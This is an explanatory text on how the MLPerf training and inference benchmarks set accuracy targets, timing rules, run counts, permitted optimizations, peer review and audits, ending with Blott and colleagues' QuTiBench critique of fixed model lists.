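MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who build new benchmarks, explains how to set the target accuracy. The builders plot accuracy against training steps and choose a point just after the curve bends. Accuracy is too erratic before the bend, and far beyond it the curve is so flat that a tiny difference in accuracy can mean many extra steps. They then try the target with roughly 10 to 100 random starting points, and every run has to reach it. Some of the DAWNBench recipes that the organizers reran would have failed that requirement.

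### What a closed entry may change

Entrants in the closed division start from the reference implementation, a plain PyTorch or TensorFlow program that defines the model and the training procedure. Code tuned for an NVIDIA GPU will not run on a Google TPU, so entrants write their own versions, which must be mathematically equivalent to the reference. The layers, starting weights, optimizer, data processing and data order must all match.

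Submitters can speed up a model while keeping it mathematically equivalent. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google did this for GNMT and Transformer. At each word, a recurrent layer in GNMT multiplies both the new input and its own previous output by weights. Only the second multiplication has to wait for the previous word, so Google moved the first out of the loop and did it for many words at once. This used the chip more efficiently without changing the mathematics. On Transformer, every TPU core had been repeating the whole weight update, which took about 45% of each step. Google instead gave each core a share of the weights to update and had the cores exchange the results.

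Entrants can also choose the number format. For the v3.0 round, Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* lists approved formats from 64-bit floating point down to 4-bit integers. If a format is too coarse for the model to reach the quality target, the entrant has no training time to report. Fast.ai's progressive resizing, in contrast, changes the data processing, so it would not qualify for the closed division.

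Otherwise, a closed entry may change only hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, and only those on a published list. In v0.5, ResNet-50 entrants could set the minibatch size and the learning-rate schedule. Mask R-CNN entrants could also set how many candidate regions the model considers in an image. Transformer entrants could choose between two versions of the Adam optimizer and set the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, the early steps during which the learning rate rises.

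The minibatch size has to be adjustable because large and small systems need different ones, and the learning rate usually has to change with it. Mattson and colleagues kept the list of adjustable settings short because finding good values takes many trial runs, so a longer list would favour companies with the most computing power. Later tests also have short lists. According to AMD, entrants in the v5.1 test of a small language model could change three settings: the minibatch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up.

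Google's ResNet-50 entry in the second round, v0.6, shows how these limits can hurt a result. It used LARS, an optimizer that sets each layer's step size by comparing the size of the layer's weights with that of its gradients. The reference version of LARS applies the learning rate as PyTorch does, while the published version applies it as Caffe does, the difference described earlier. Kumar and colleagues tried both versions on the same 1,024 TPU chips with a minibatch of 32,768.

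| Version of LARS | Momentum | Epochs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference formula, as submitted | 0.9 | 72.8 | 76.9 s |
| Published formula | 0.9 | 70.6 | 72.4 s |
| Published formula, retuned | 0.929 | 64 | 67.1 s |

The retuned run was 13% faster, almost entirely because it needed fewer epochs. The closed division did not allow entrants to tune momentum, so Google could not submit the faster time there. A customer with the same machine could use the faster settings, so the official result understates what the system can do. This matters little for comparing systems if rivals would gain about as much from the same change. That is plausible because the change is mathematical, but nobody tested it here.

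MLPerf also lets a team adopt another team's hyperparameters for a test during the review after the deadline and resubmit, provided it changes nothing else in its hardware or software. This improved several entries in the first two rounds. Teams mostly borrowed from systems of similar size, but the settings worked across different processors, number formats and software libraries. DAWNBench had no such rule, so a team with credits to spend on tuning kept its advantage until it published its code.

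### When the clock runs

Since v0.6, timing has started when the system first touches the training or validation data and stopped when the model reaches the target on the validation data. Mattson and colleagues exclude three kinds of preparation from the measured time.

- **Starting the system.** A cluster may run diagnostics on every machine before a job, and how long this takes depends on the administrator's choices and the queue.
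- **Creating the model, up to 20 minutes.** Some frameworks compile the whole network before training. This takes a negligible share of a long industrial job but could take up most of a benchmark run that lasts minutes. The limit discourages compilers too slow for practical use.
- **Reformatting the data.** Teams usually convert a dataset once and reuse it many times, and a compulsory file format would favour some systems. Entrants may not move work that belongs to training into this stage, for example by saving several crops of each photograph in advance.

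For the largest systems, the excluded time can exceed the measured time. The 20-minute allowance is more than 15 times as long as Google's 76.9-second run. Excluding this time is reasonable if the benchmark represents jobs that last days, but someone who trains small models on a large cluster would wait much longer than the published figure.

Time spent testing the model does count towards the result. In v0.6, ResNet-50 entrants tested accuracy every four epochs, so a run that narrowly missed the target at epoch 72 had to continue to epoch 76, which made it about 6% longer. More frequent tests would shorten this delay but take more time themselves. *Contributing* describes this trade-off for a test based on the language model GPT-3. The working group chose a schedule in which testing took about 8% of the run and one extra round of training added about 4%. Kumar and colleagues complained that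 a large TPU system was so fast that it had to switch between training and testing every few seconds, which production jobs do not do. Google rewrote its software to run both on the same chips in one loop.

### From several runs to one score

In their conference slides, Mattson and colleagues call time to train the "least bad choice" of measure, because it is expensive to obtain and varies from run to run. To limit the effect of luck, v0.5 required five runs for image tests and ten for the others. The designers chose these numbers so that 90% of results from the same system would fall within 5% of each other on image tests and within 10% on the rest. Later requirements varied more between tests. In v3.0, a medical imaging test with a small dataset and very erratic training times required 40 runs, while the GPT-3 test required only three because each run was so expensive.

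If a system trains ResNet-50 five times and takes 61.0, 58.4, 60.2, 66.9 and 59.3 minutes, MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the other three. The result is (61.0 + 60.2 + 59.3) ÷ 3, or about 60.2 minutes. Under DAWNBench's rules, the team could have reported its fastest time, 58.4 minutes. In v0.5, MLPerf converted this average into a speed relative to the untuned reference implementation on a single NVIDIA P100 GPU. Later rounds report the time itself.

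Even with averaging, a team might get a lucky set of runs, or change the training in some small way that makes the model learn faster but isn't equivalent to the reference. By 2021 MLPerf had improved its method by adding reference convergence points (Kanter, 2021, *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*). A reference convergence point is the number of epochs, or training examples, that the reference implementation needs on average at a given minibatch size. The builders of a test measure it at three or more minibatch sizes, using 16- or 32-bit arithmetic and at least twice as many runs as an entrant has to submit. For RetinaNet, an object detector in the v5.1 round, the reference needed 4 epochs with a minibatch of 256 and about 15 with 4,096.

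A checking program compares each entry with these figures. If an entry converged in fewer epochs than the reference did with the same hyperparameters, its time is scaled up to match the expected number of epochs, as MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* explains. In the invented example, if the runs averaged 38 epochs and the reference needs 40, the adjusted result is 60.2 × 40/38, or about 63.4 minutes. The checker can also reject an entry that converges too fast. It does not adjust for slow convergence, so if a number format saves time per step but needs extra epochs, the result includes the time those epochs take.

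This rule makes the closed division more of a hardware and software test than DAWNBench was. Once a team has chosen its minibatch size, it gains nothing from needing fewer epochs than the reference, so it can improve its result only by making each epoch faster. Teams must still complete the full run to show that the model reaches the target.

The adjustment depends on good reference figures. Few entrants use the exact minibatch sizes the builders measured, so the checker estimates figures for the sizes in between. It is supposed to discard any measured point that lies above the line joining its neighbours, then recheck the point before it. A GitHub issue in an MLCommons repository describes a bug that skipped the recheck. A reference figure that was too high could then remain and make legitimate entries with a similar minibatch size look suspiciously fast. The checker could reject those entries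 or lengthen their times.

Even after averaging, results on image tests have an error of roughly 2.5% either way, which leaves the order of some close finishes uncertain. In v0.6, Google trained ResNet-50 in 76.9 seconds, and NVIDIA reported 80 seconds with 1,536 GPUs. The gap is 4%, so if the error was similar in 2019, the two were effectively tied.

### Review by competitors

Each entrant submits its code, a description of the hardware and software, and the logs of every run by the deadline. Programs check for missing files and forbidden settings, and then the entrants review one another's work in private. Under a 2024 version of MLPerf's submission rules, each entrant must review at least one other entry, and the organizers pair companies that submitted similar numbers of results.

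An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The accused team can accept the objection and fix its code, or defend the code before a review committee of entrants' representatives and MLPerf officials. The committee tries to reach agreement and otherwise votes, with one vote for each company that entered. Officials vote only to break ties, and if none is able and willing to, a random number generator is used. A team that cannot satisfy the committee must withdraw its result or move it to the open division. The committee can overlook errors that affect performance by less than 2% in total and do not change the ranking. In the third week after the deadline, teams declare which hyperparameters they will borrow, and MLPerf publishes the results and code the following week.

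Companies may vote on complaints about their own entries. The justification given in the rules is a "balance of interests", since nearly everyone on the committee competes with everyone else. The TPC instead has an independent auditor check each result. Rivals are probably better than most auditors at spotting a trick in unfamiliar code, and have good reason to look for one. But the committee's debates and votes are confidential, so outsiders cannot learn which objections it rejected. They can inspect the published code, and any MLCommons member may challenge a result later. If the challenge passes a first screening, someone without a conflict of interest investigates it. Mattson and colleagues noted that nobody had independently checked whether the results of the first two rounds could be reproduced.

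### The open division and the availability labels

The open division is close to DAWNBench's original rules. Entrants must use the same dataset and quality measure as the closed division, but may change the model, the optimizer and how they handle the data. They still publish their code and logs. MLPerf lists the results in a separate table because they are meant to show new ideas, and a fast time may have little to do with the machine. Nobody entered in v0.5, and the first open entry, in v0.6, used the standard model, according to HPCwire (2019), which carried MLPerf's announcement. In their 2020 slides, Mattson and colleagues were still asking for entrants.

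Each result in either division also has a label for whether customers can get the system.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | Customers can buy the hardware or rent it in the cloud, and the software is supported for general use |
| Preview | The system is not yet available but soon will be |
| Research, development or internal | A prototype, an experiment or a system for the company's own use |

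Under the 2024 rules, an "available" system must have a price, at least one outside customer must already have rented or received it, and others must be able to get one within a reasonable time. A company that enters a preview system has to enter it again as an available one, normally in the next round or after 140 days, and match or beat its earlier performance. Otherwise MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid. Without this rule, a chipmaker could advertise the speed of a chip that it never sold. The software requirement also makes it harder to win with a special program that no customer would use.

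### Why there is no overall score

MLPerf publishes a separate time for each test and does not combine them into one score. A combined score would need weights, and Mattson and colleagues saw no choice of weights that would suit both a company that translates text and one that recommends films. Many entrants also skip tests. A startup might do so because its chip is built for only one kind of model. NVIDIA entered six of the seven tests in v0.5 and left out MiniGo, which relied heavily on CPUs and so gained little from more GPUs. Some tests cannot make use of the largest systems. Kumar and colleagues could not get Mask R-CNN to reach its target with a minibatch above 128, which is less than one example per chip on a system with a thousand chips.

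Even on a single test, a company can cut its time by adding chips, so MLPerf lists the number of processors and accelerators beside each result. Kanter advises readers not to compare speed per chip between a system with 8 processors and one with 4,000, because efficiency falls as systems grow. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to state differences in round, division, availability and chip count.

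### What changed between v0.5 and v0.6

MLPerf published its second round in July 2019, with entries from five organizations, up from three. The rounds were six months apart and used the same underlying hardware, so comparing them shows how much results improved without new chips. Mattson and colleagues found that the fastest 16-chip entries had become 1.3 times as fast on average. The fastest entries overall used far more chips than before. The paper's text gives the average increase as 5.5 times, but a caption gives 5.5 as the maximum, so the typical increase may have been smaller.

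The rules had changed as well.

| Change in v0.6 | Effect on the times |
|---|---|
| Higher targets: ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 75.9%, SSD from 21.2 to 23 mAP, GNMT from 21.8 to 24 BLEU | Longer |
| LARS allowed for ResNet-50 | Shorter on large systems, which could use bigger minibatches |
| A few more hyperparameters open to tuning | Shorter, with some further scaling |
| Clock starts when the system first reads the data | Shorter, especially on large systems |
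| Faster game engine and a new quality test for MiniGo | Not comparable with v0.5 |
| Recommendation suspended until a larger dataset was ready | No result |

The 1.3-fold gain at 16 chips probably came mostly from better software, because LARS helps mainly with very large minibatches, start-up time is a small part of a long run, and the higher targets made three of the tests harder. NVIDIA's figures also suggest this. Its software made an epoch up to 1.75 times as fast, and the time per epoch does not depend on the target or on when the clock starts. However, 1.75 was NVIDIA's best case, and the company chose which figure to publish.

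Rule changes had much more to do with the growth in system size. With LARS, the v0.6 reference for ResNet-50 reached a higher accuracy in 72 epochs with a minibatch of 32,768, while v0.5 entries could need more epochs with a minibatch half that size. The new starting point for the clock also mattered at this scale, since one minute of start-up would have made Google's ResNet-50 time almost 80% longer. On Transformer, Google could train with a minibatch of 2,048 only after tuning two further settings of the Adam optimizer. Neither is on the list that Mattson and colleagues published, so they were probably among the settings that v0.6 newly allowed entrants to tune.

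Engineering also accounted for some of the growth. Outside ResNet-50, Google's minibatches at most doubled as its systems grew, so Google needed other ways to use the extra chips. For SSD, it split each image across four TPU cores, which together worked 1.6 times as fast as one. It also accepted 22% more training epochs when the minibatch rose from 256 to 1,024, and a further 27% at 2,048. Mattson and colleagues did not work out how much of the 5.5-fold increase came from the rules and how much from such techniques.

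Software continued to improve after v0.6, and Kanter found speedups of up to 2.1 times on identical single servers between v0.5 and v0.7. A buyer who sees one new chip beat another by 30% in the closed division therefore cannot assume the lead will last, because the slower chip may only have less mature software. Customers benefit from much of this software work. For example, NVIDIA put its combined convolution and normalization steps, one source of its v0.6 speedup, into version 7.6 of cuDNN, the library that most frameworks already used on its GPUs.

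## MLPerf Inference, from 2019: answering queries within a time limit

In June 2019 MLPerf launched a second suite, for inference. Its closed division fixes even more than the training suite does, because every entrant runs the same models with the same trained weights. People use trained models in different ways, so MLPerf measures speed in four scenarios, each with its own metric.

### Why inference needs several measures

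Turning speech into text on a phone requires low latency, because the phone handles one request at a time and its owner notices delays. When a company labels a photo archive overnight, nobody is waiting for any single picture, so the job requires high throughput instead. A system may be good at one and poor at the other.

The main reason is batching, which means processing several inputs together. An accelerator can read each of the model's weights from memory once and apply it to the whole batch, so a larger batch usually raises throughput. It also raises latency, because the first input has to wait for the others to arrive and then for the whole batch to finish.

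Systems can also gain speed by giving up accuracy. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for identifying cat photographs but risky for detecting pedestrians. Published image classifiers had top-1 accuracies between 55% and 83%, and the computation they needed varied by a factor of 50. DAWNBench let entrants switch between such models, whereas MLPerf's inference suite began with a fixed set of five models.

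| Task | Model | Score at 32-bit precision | Share of that score required | Server time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, heavy | ResNet-50 v1.5 | 76.46% top-1 | 99% | 15 ms |
| Image classification, light | MobileNet-v1 | 71.68% top-1 | 98% | 10 ms |
| Object detection, heavy | SSD with ResNet-34 | 20 mAP | 99% | 100 ms |
| Object detection, light | SSD with MobileNet-v1 | 22 mAP | 99% | 10 ms |
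| Translation | GNMT | 23.9 BLEU | 99% | 250 ms |

MobileNet is a small network for phones, with about a sixth of ResNet-50's weights. The heavy object detector takes images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, a size chosen largely on the advice of customers in the car industry and industrial automation. The designers found no suitable public collection of large images, so they enlarged images from COCO.

### The four scenarios

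Reddi and colleagues chose the scenarios after surveying MLPerf's members, who included both chipmakers and their customers.

| Scenario | How queries arrive | Result | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One input at a time, each sent as soon as the system answers the last | 90th-percentile latency | Autocomplete on a phone |
| Multistream (v0.5) | A group of inputs at a fixed interval | Largest group the system can handle on time | Driver assistance with several cameras |
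| Server | One input at a time, at random moments | Highest query rate at which nearly all answers meet the time limit | A translation website |
| Offline | All inputs at once | Inputs processed per second | Sorting a photo collection |

The 90th-percentile latency is the time within which the system answers 90% of queries. It is more useful than the average for judging how often users will be kept waiting.

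In the original multistream scenario, a new group of inputs arrived every 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the task. If the system was still working on the previous group, it skipped an interval and all later groups were delayed by one interval. No more than 1% of groups could cause a skip. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Inference* reports that the company's Jetson Xavier, a chip for small devices, could handle groups of 100 images with ResNet-50 but groups of only two with the heavy object detector.

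These runs took between 2.5 and 7 hours. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, from v2.0 onward every group has eight inputs, the next group arrives as soon as the system finishes the previous one, and the result is the 99th-percentile latency. The newer version is easier to run but no longer tests whether a system can keep up with cameras that send pictures at a fixed rate.

The server scenario imitates the uneven traffic of a website. Queries follow a Poisson process, arriving independently at a steady average rate but with bursts and lulls. At 5,200 queries per second, an average of 78 arrive in any 15 milliseconds, but about one such window in a hundred has 100 or more, so the system needs spare capacity. The reported result is latency-bounded throughput, the highest average rate at which no more than 1% of answers miss the time limit (3% for translation).

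A team entering the server scenario has to decide how long to let queries collect before running them. NVIDIA describes software that gathers as many queries as it can within the time limit and then processes them as one batch. Teams don't face this decision in the offline scenario, because all the inputs are available from the start and the system can process them in any order.

MLPerf later needed different time limits for chatbots because they produce their answers a word at a time. A newer suite, Endpoints, sends the kind of traffic that AI agents generate (NVIDIA, 2026).

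### One server run, from loading to accuracy check

MLPerf supplies LoadGen, the program that sends the queries and times the answers. Entrants write the software that answers the queries. They may not change LoadGen, which can check whether anyone has altered its code.

1. LoadGen tells the system which photographs to load. The system reads them into memory and prepares them, for example by cropping them to the right size. It can also compile the model at this stage. None of this counts towards the result.
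2. The system signals that it is ready, and LoadGen starts the clock.
3. LoadGen picks photographs at random, with repeats possible, and sends them at random moments that average out to the rate the team is aiming for. A number called a random seed determines the sequence.
4. The system groups the waiting photographs into batches, runs the model and returns the answers. For each query, LoadGen records the time between sending it and receiving the reply.
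5. Once LoadGen has sent at least 270,336 queries and at least 60 seconds have passed, it stops sending and waits for the remaining answers. If more than 1% of the answers took longer than 15 milliseconds, the run is invalid.
6. In a separate run, LoadGen goes through the whole dataset and logs every answer. A script, also supplied by MLPerf, compares the answers with the correct labels.

Separating the speed run from the accuracy run keeps answer logging from slowing the system while LoadGen times it. It also lets submitters cheat by returning fast, wrong answers in the speed run, and one of the audit tests checks for this.

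The team has to find the highest passing rate by trial and error. In v0.5 it then had to complete five server runs, and the lowest result counted. That rule was stricter than the training suite's, which averages the middle runs, and much stricter than DAWNBench's, under which one good run was enough. MLCommons' *Submission Generation* now requires only a single speed run in each scenario.

LoadGen has no information about the model, the data format or how to score an answer, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference LoadGen python bindings*. The same program can therefore test any model. In *MLHarness*, Chang, Pu and colleagues (2021) kept LoadGen and the accuracy script, replaced the rest with their own software and tested models that were not on MLPerf's list. This also means LoadGen cannot verify that a team has entered the right time limit for its model, so it logs the settings for reviewers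 to check.

The 15-millisecond limit covers only part of the delay a website's user would experience. Preparing the image is untimed because Reddi and colleagues could not find a version of that step that was fair to everyone. A device with a built-in camera can deliver pictures to memory in the ideal format, while a website has to decode whatever its users upload. The original test also left out the network, since the queries started in the system's own memory. MLPerf later added a network division, in which queries have to cross a physical network and the time spent decompressing them counts.

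### How many queries are enough

A short run might meet the time limit by luck, so the designers decided how long a run should be using the same mathematics that pollsters use to choose a sample size. Each query either meets the limit or misses it, like a yes-or-no answer in a poll, and a larger sample gives a more certain estimate of the true share of queries that meet it.

The number of queries depends on the share p that must arrive on time, the margin of error and the confidence level. MLPerf sets the margin at one-twentieth of the permitted share of late answers:

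margin = (1 − p) ÷ 20

queries = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here z comes from the normal distribution and is about 2.576 for 99% confidence, so z² is about 6.6349. For a 99th-percentile limit, p is 0.99 and the margin is 0.01 ÷ 20, or 0.0005. Dividing p × (1 − p), which is 0.0099, by 0.0005² gives 39,600, and multiplying that by 6.6349 gives 262,742 queries. MLPerf rounds this up to the next multiple of 8,192, which is 270,336.

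If exactly 1% of the answers in such a run are late, then by the formula the system's true share of late answers is between 0.95% and 1.05%, with 99% confidence. A 90th-percentile limit requires 23,886 queries, about an eleventh as many, because the permitted share of late answers is ten times as large and the margin of error grows with it. The translation test has a 97th-percentile limit and requires 85,811 queries, which MLPerf rounds up to 90,112.

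The formula holds for independent queries, but those in a real queue are not independent, because one burst of traffic can make dozens of neighbouring answers late together. The 270,336 queries therefore contain less information than the same number of independent ones, and the true margin is probably wider than 0.05 percentage points. The sample is so large, though, that this is unlikely to change many rankings.

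The length of a run depends on the system's speed. A system that answers 5,200 queries per second finishes 270,336 queries in 52 seconds, so it must keep running until the 60-second minimum, which gives the chip's power management time to settle. A system that answers 126 queries per second, the rate NVIDIA reported for its 70-watt Turing chip on the heavy object detector, needs 36 minutes per run.

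Single-stream runs need only 1,024 queries, so that phones and other small devices can finish quickly. By the same formula, a slow device that stops at 1,024 has a margin of about 2.4 percentage points, so the latency it reports as its 90th percentile could be anything from about the 88th to the 92nd. Small latency differences between slow devices in this scenario therefore mean little.

A team can still repeat the test and submit its best result. MLPerf (2019) warned in its draft rules that about one run in 100 would come out slightly better by chance, and called choosing that run "very naughty". Later versions of LoadGen have an early-stopping check, which can allow a run to end before it reaches the full number of queries. AMD shows output from its v6.0 entry that is marked "VALID" and lists this check alongside the minimum duration and minimum number of queries.

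### The accuracy window

Entrants start from weights that MLPerf provides in 32-bit precision. Most entrants quantize the weights, which somewhat reduces accuracy, so the rules set a minimum score, which for most models is 99% of the original. ResNet-50 scores 76.46% at full precision, so an entry has to reach 75.70%, a difference of about 380 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

Reddi and colleagues had found in early trials that 8-bit versions of most models could stay within 1% of the original accuracy without retraining, but the small MobileNet models could not. The designers retrained the MobileNet models so that rounding their weights would reduce accuracy less, allowed a 2% loss for the classifier, lowered the target for the light object detector to 22 mAP and gave entrants ready-made 8-bit versions. Without these changes, phone-chip makers would have had to run the test at a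 precision that few phones would use.

An entry gains nothing by scoring above the minimum accuracy, so teams have good reason to give up as much accuracy as the rules allow. MLPerf later added stricter versions of some tests, including medical imaging and language processing, for applications where even a 1% loss matters. These versions require 99.9% of the original score.

### What entrants may and may not optimize

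The rules prohibit certain practices and allow nearly any other that keeps the model equivalent. Quantization is the most important permitted change. The approved formats in v0.5 ranged from 32-bit floating point to 4-bit integers, and teams could use different formats for different parts of the model. They could choose the rounding scales by running the model on a small calibration dataset that MLPerf provided.

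Teams may also fuse operations, replace a complicated function with a close approximation, process queries out of order and change the batch size during a run. NVIDIA used several of these methods for translation. It combined three of the steps that select the next word into one. It also used 8-bit integers for much of the part of the model that writes the translation, and 16 or 32 bits for the rest.

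The closed division bans retraining because results would otherwise reflect training skill rather than hardware. The largest companies have teams of specialists who can adjust a model and a chip to suit each other, but small chipmakers do not. The draft rules also required the description of a quantization method to be far smaller than the weights it produced, so that a team could not write out a new set of weights and present it as quantization.

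MLPerf bans pruning, or deleting weights or whole layers that contribute little, for a similar reason. Two entrants who pruned differently would no longer be running the same model. AMD later cut the depth of the language model Llama 3.1 405B by 21% and reported 82% more throughput, a gain more than large enough to hide the difference between two competing chips. Reddi and colleagues admitted that the ban might not reflect how companies really deploy models, and critics have since repeated this objection.

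Caching means storing an answer and returning it when the same query comes again. Real services do this. Google Translate, for example, does not retranslate "I love you" each time someone asks. But the share of repeated queries varies so much between services that the designers saw no realistic way to include caching in the benchmark. The test datasets are also small enough that a large system could store every answer and hardly need to run the model.

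The remaining bans cover tricks that would not work outside the test. A team may not use the known random seed to prepare for the next burst of queries, since real traffic is unpredictable. It also may not tune its software to the statistics of the test images. Under the 2024 rules, MLPerf releases the seeds only a week before the deadline, which leaves little time to exploit them.

### The first round and its audits

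By the deadline of 11 October 2019, 14 organizations had submitted more than 600 results, among them Alibaba, Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and the Polytechnic University of Milan. The November announcement, hosted by MLCommons, covered the 595 results that passed, 166 in the closed division and 429 in the open division. The open division, which had no entries in the first training round, received entries with 4-bit arithmetic, different models and tighter time limits than the closed division's rules set.

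Entrants submitted about 180 closed results, and reviewers found about 40 problems in them. Some results missed the accuracy target or the time limit, some came from runs with too few queries, and some entrants had misread the rules. Only about 14 closed results were left unpublished, so teams presumably corrected most of the problems during the review. Automatic checks found many of the problems, which kept the work manageable for the three or so engineers who reviewed the submissions by hand.

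That is a high error rate for companies that were testing their own products and knew competitors would read the code. It suggests that speed claims deserve a good deal of caution when nobody has checked the accuracy or counted the queries.

Some entrants keep their software secret, so reviewers cannot always find violations by reading code. MLPerf therefore wrote tests that check each system's behavior for signs of a violation.

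| Audit test | What it does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the speed run | Logs a random selection of answers during the speed run and compares them with the accuracy run | Fast but wrong answers |
| Repeated queries | Times one run in which all inputs differ and one with repeats | Caching, if the repeats run much faster |
| New random seeds | Replaces the official seeds | Tuning to the known traffic |
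| Different data | Replaces the dataset | Stored answers |

Entrants now run the required tests themselves and submit the logs. In the 2024 rules, the newest kinds of model had the least automatic checking. ResNet-50 had to pass three tests and the language model Llama 2 70B one, while the language model GPT-J and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL had none to pass.

MLPerf can also send an auditor. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (2022) describes a procedure that takes from four hours to several days. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the machine, compares its parts with the published description and reruns any tests they choose. The new results should be within about 2% of the published ones.

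To expose stored answers, Jiang also suggests that the auditor ask the company to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer, and run it again. A system that computes its answers will be about as fast as before but much less accurate. If the accuracy stays high, the answers cannot be coming from the damaged model. To check that the software wasn't built only for the benchmark, the auditor can ask for evidence that it also speeds up other models, or the same model with layers of a different size.

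### What a time limit costs

NVIDIA published its server and offline results side by side for two Turing-generation chips. The figures are inputs per second for each chip.

| Model | 70-watt chip, offline | 70-watt chip, server | Loss | 280-watt chip, offline | 280-watt chip, server | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1 | 17,726 | 16,884 | 5% | 55,597 | 49,775 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 5,622 | 5,193 | 8% | 16,563 | 15,008 | 9% |
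| SSD with MobileNet-v1 | 7,609 | 7,078 | 7% | 22,945 | 20,503 | 11% |
| SSD with ResNet-34 | 137 | 126 | 8% | 415 | 388 | 7% |
| GNMT | 354 | 198 | 44% | 1,061 | 654 | 38% |

Other companies' systems had the same problem, often worse. Reddi and colleagues compared 11 closed-division systems, and all of them were slower under a time limit. They lost 39% to 55% of their speed on translation and 3% to 35% on ResNet-50, where the average loss was about 20%. On MobileNet the average loss was under 10%.

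Translation probably suffers most because sentences vary in length, while every photograph in the test is the same size. A short sentence batched with a long one may have to wait for it to finish. Reddi and colleagues also point to GNMT's more complex structure and to differences in how well companies had optimized their software, but they did not measure how much each factor contributed.

Peak throughput is therefore a poor basis for planning a service. A translation website that has to handle 10,000 sentences per second would need 29 of the 70-watt chips based on the offline figure, but 51 based on the server figure. Buyers cannot correct for this by reducing every offline figure by the same percentage, because server throughput was 3% lower than offline throughput for one system running ResNet-50 and 35% lower for another.

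The time limit can also change how chips compare. On translation, the 280-watt chip was 3.0 times as fast as the 70-watt chip offline and 3.3 times as fast under the time limit. On ResNet-50, the ratio fell from 2.95 to 2.89. Both chips are from the same generation and run one company's software. The gap could change more between rival designs, because some chips need much larger batches than others to work efficiently.

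A model's speed has to be measured, because the number of arithmetic operations it needs doesn't reliably predict it. The heavy object detector needs 175 times as many operations per image as the light one, but it was only 50 to 60 times slower on the ten systems that ran both.

Server rates are still lower than offline rates. MLCommons' *Image Classification using ResNet50*, a guide for entrants in recent rounds, advises them to expect a server rate of around 80% of the offline rate, and below 50% on some systems. In the first round, companies could choose their scenarios, and the closed division had 67 offline results but 33 server results, so at least 34 offline results had no matching server result. MLCommons has since made both scenarios compulsory for most data-centre tests.

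## The objection to a fixed list of models, from 2019

A closed MLPerf result shows how fast a system runs one of MLPerf's models. Many customers run other models, and a company that designs its own network can choose one that suits its chip. In 2019 Blott and colleagues argued that a benchmark has to allow for this. Two of the four worked for Xilinx, which made FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. That gave them a commercial interest in flexible rules, but the argument also applies to other specialized chips.

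### Why a fixed model may favour some chips

Chips differ in the number formats they handle well. *Data Visualization for Benchmarking Neural Networks in Different Hardware Platforms* (Vasilciuc, 2021) lists theoretical peaks for Xilinx's ZCU104 FPGA board of 4.6 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, 8.8 trillion with 4-bit numbers and 30.7 trillion with 2-bit numbers. NVIDIA's TX2, a small GPU for embedded devices, peaks at 0.67 trillion with 32-bit numbers and 1.33 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and gets no faster with fewer bits. A test that required 16-bit arithmetic would suit the GPU but would not use the FPGA's main advantage, its speed with 8 or fewer bits.

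Using fewer bits per number usually reduces accuracy, but Blott and colleagues cite several studies in which larger layers recovered some of the loss. The best model for an FPGA may therefore be a wide network with very few bits per number, while the best for a GPU may be a narrower network at 16 bits. If a benchmark requires both to run the narrow network, the result understates what the FPGA can do.

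Pruning also saves more time on some chips than on others. Deleting individual weights leaves scattered zeros, which save time only on a chip that can skip them. Deleting whole filters leaves a smaller network with a regular structure, which runs faster on a wider range of chips.

A fixed list could also give established chipmakers an advantage. For the inference suite, Reddi and colleagues deliberately chose models that the industry had already studied and could run efficiently. Companies used ResNet-50 more often than any other network in their speed claims, and Reddi and colleagues preferred MobileNet-v1 to the newer v2 because more people had adopted it. Familiar models make entry easier, but a company that has already spent years tuning its software for them has less new work to do than a startup.

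The first inference round included closed-division results from CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs, signal processors and purpose-built chips, so the rules didn't shut out unusual hardware. It is harder to tell whether the rules treated these designs fairly. Reddi and colleagues cite an estimate that over 100 companies were developing inference chips, but only 14 organizations entered. A company whose chip ran ResNet-50 badly had good reason not to enter, though others may not have had a chip ready.

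ResNet-50, the most popular model, drew just under three times as many results as GNMT, the least popular. Reddi and colleagues took this spread as a sign that they had picked representative tasks. But the number of entries mainly shows which models chipmakers wanted to publish results for, and their customers may have been running other models.

### QuTiBench's four levels

Blott and colleagues proposed their own suite, QuTiBench, named for quantization and its tiers of tests. A designer can get a rough answer immediately from the lowest tier, or a better one from the higher tiers with more work.

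| Level | What it covers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations from the published figures for the chip and the model | An upper limit on speed, with no test run |
| 1 | Single layers in several number formats | The speed of the arithmetic, much as in DeepBench |
| 2 | Short stacks of layers | Delays from moving data between layers |
| 3 | Whole models doing a real task | Speed, latency and power, together with accuracy |

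Level 0 uses a roofline model, which assumes that either the chip's arithmetic or its memory sets the limit:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a model does for each byte the chip fetches from memory. ResNet-50 needs 7.7 billion operations per image and has 25.5 million weights. With 8-bit numbers each weight is one byte, so the model does about 302 operations per byte. The ZCU104 board can fetch 19.2 billion bytes per second, enough for 5.8 trillion operations. It can perform only 4.6 trillion operations per second, so arithmetic limits it to at most about 600 images per second. The calculation assumes that the chip fetches every weight again for each image and keeps all intermediate results on the chip.

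At level 3, contributors may prune or quantize a model or use a different one for the same task. DAWNBench and MLPerf set a minimum accuracy and then compare speed. Blott and colleagues instead plot every result on a chart of accuracy against speed and draw a line, called a Pareto curve, through the results that no other result beats on both. A reader who needs at least 75% accuracy picks the fastest result that reaches 75%, and a reader who needs only 65% can use the same chart.

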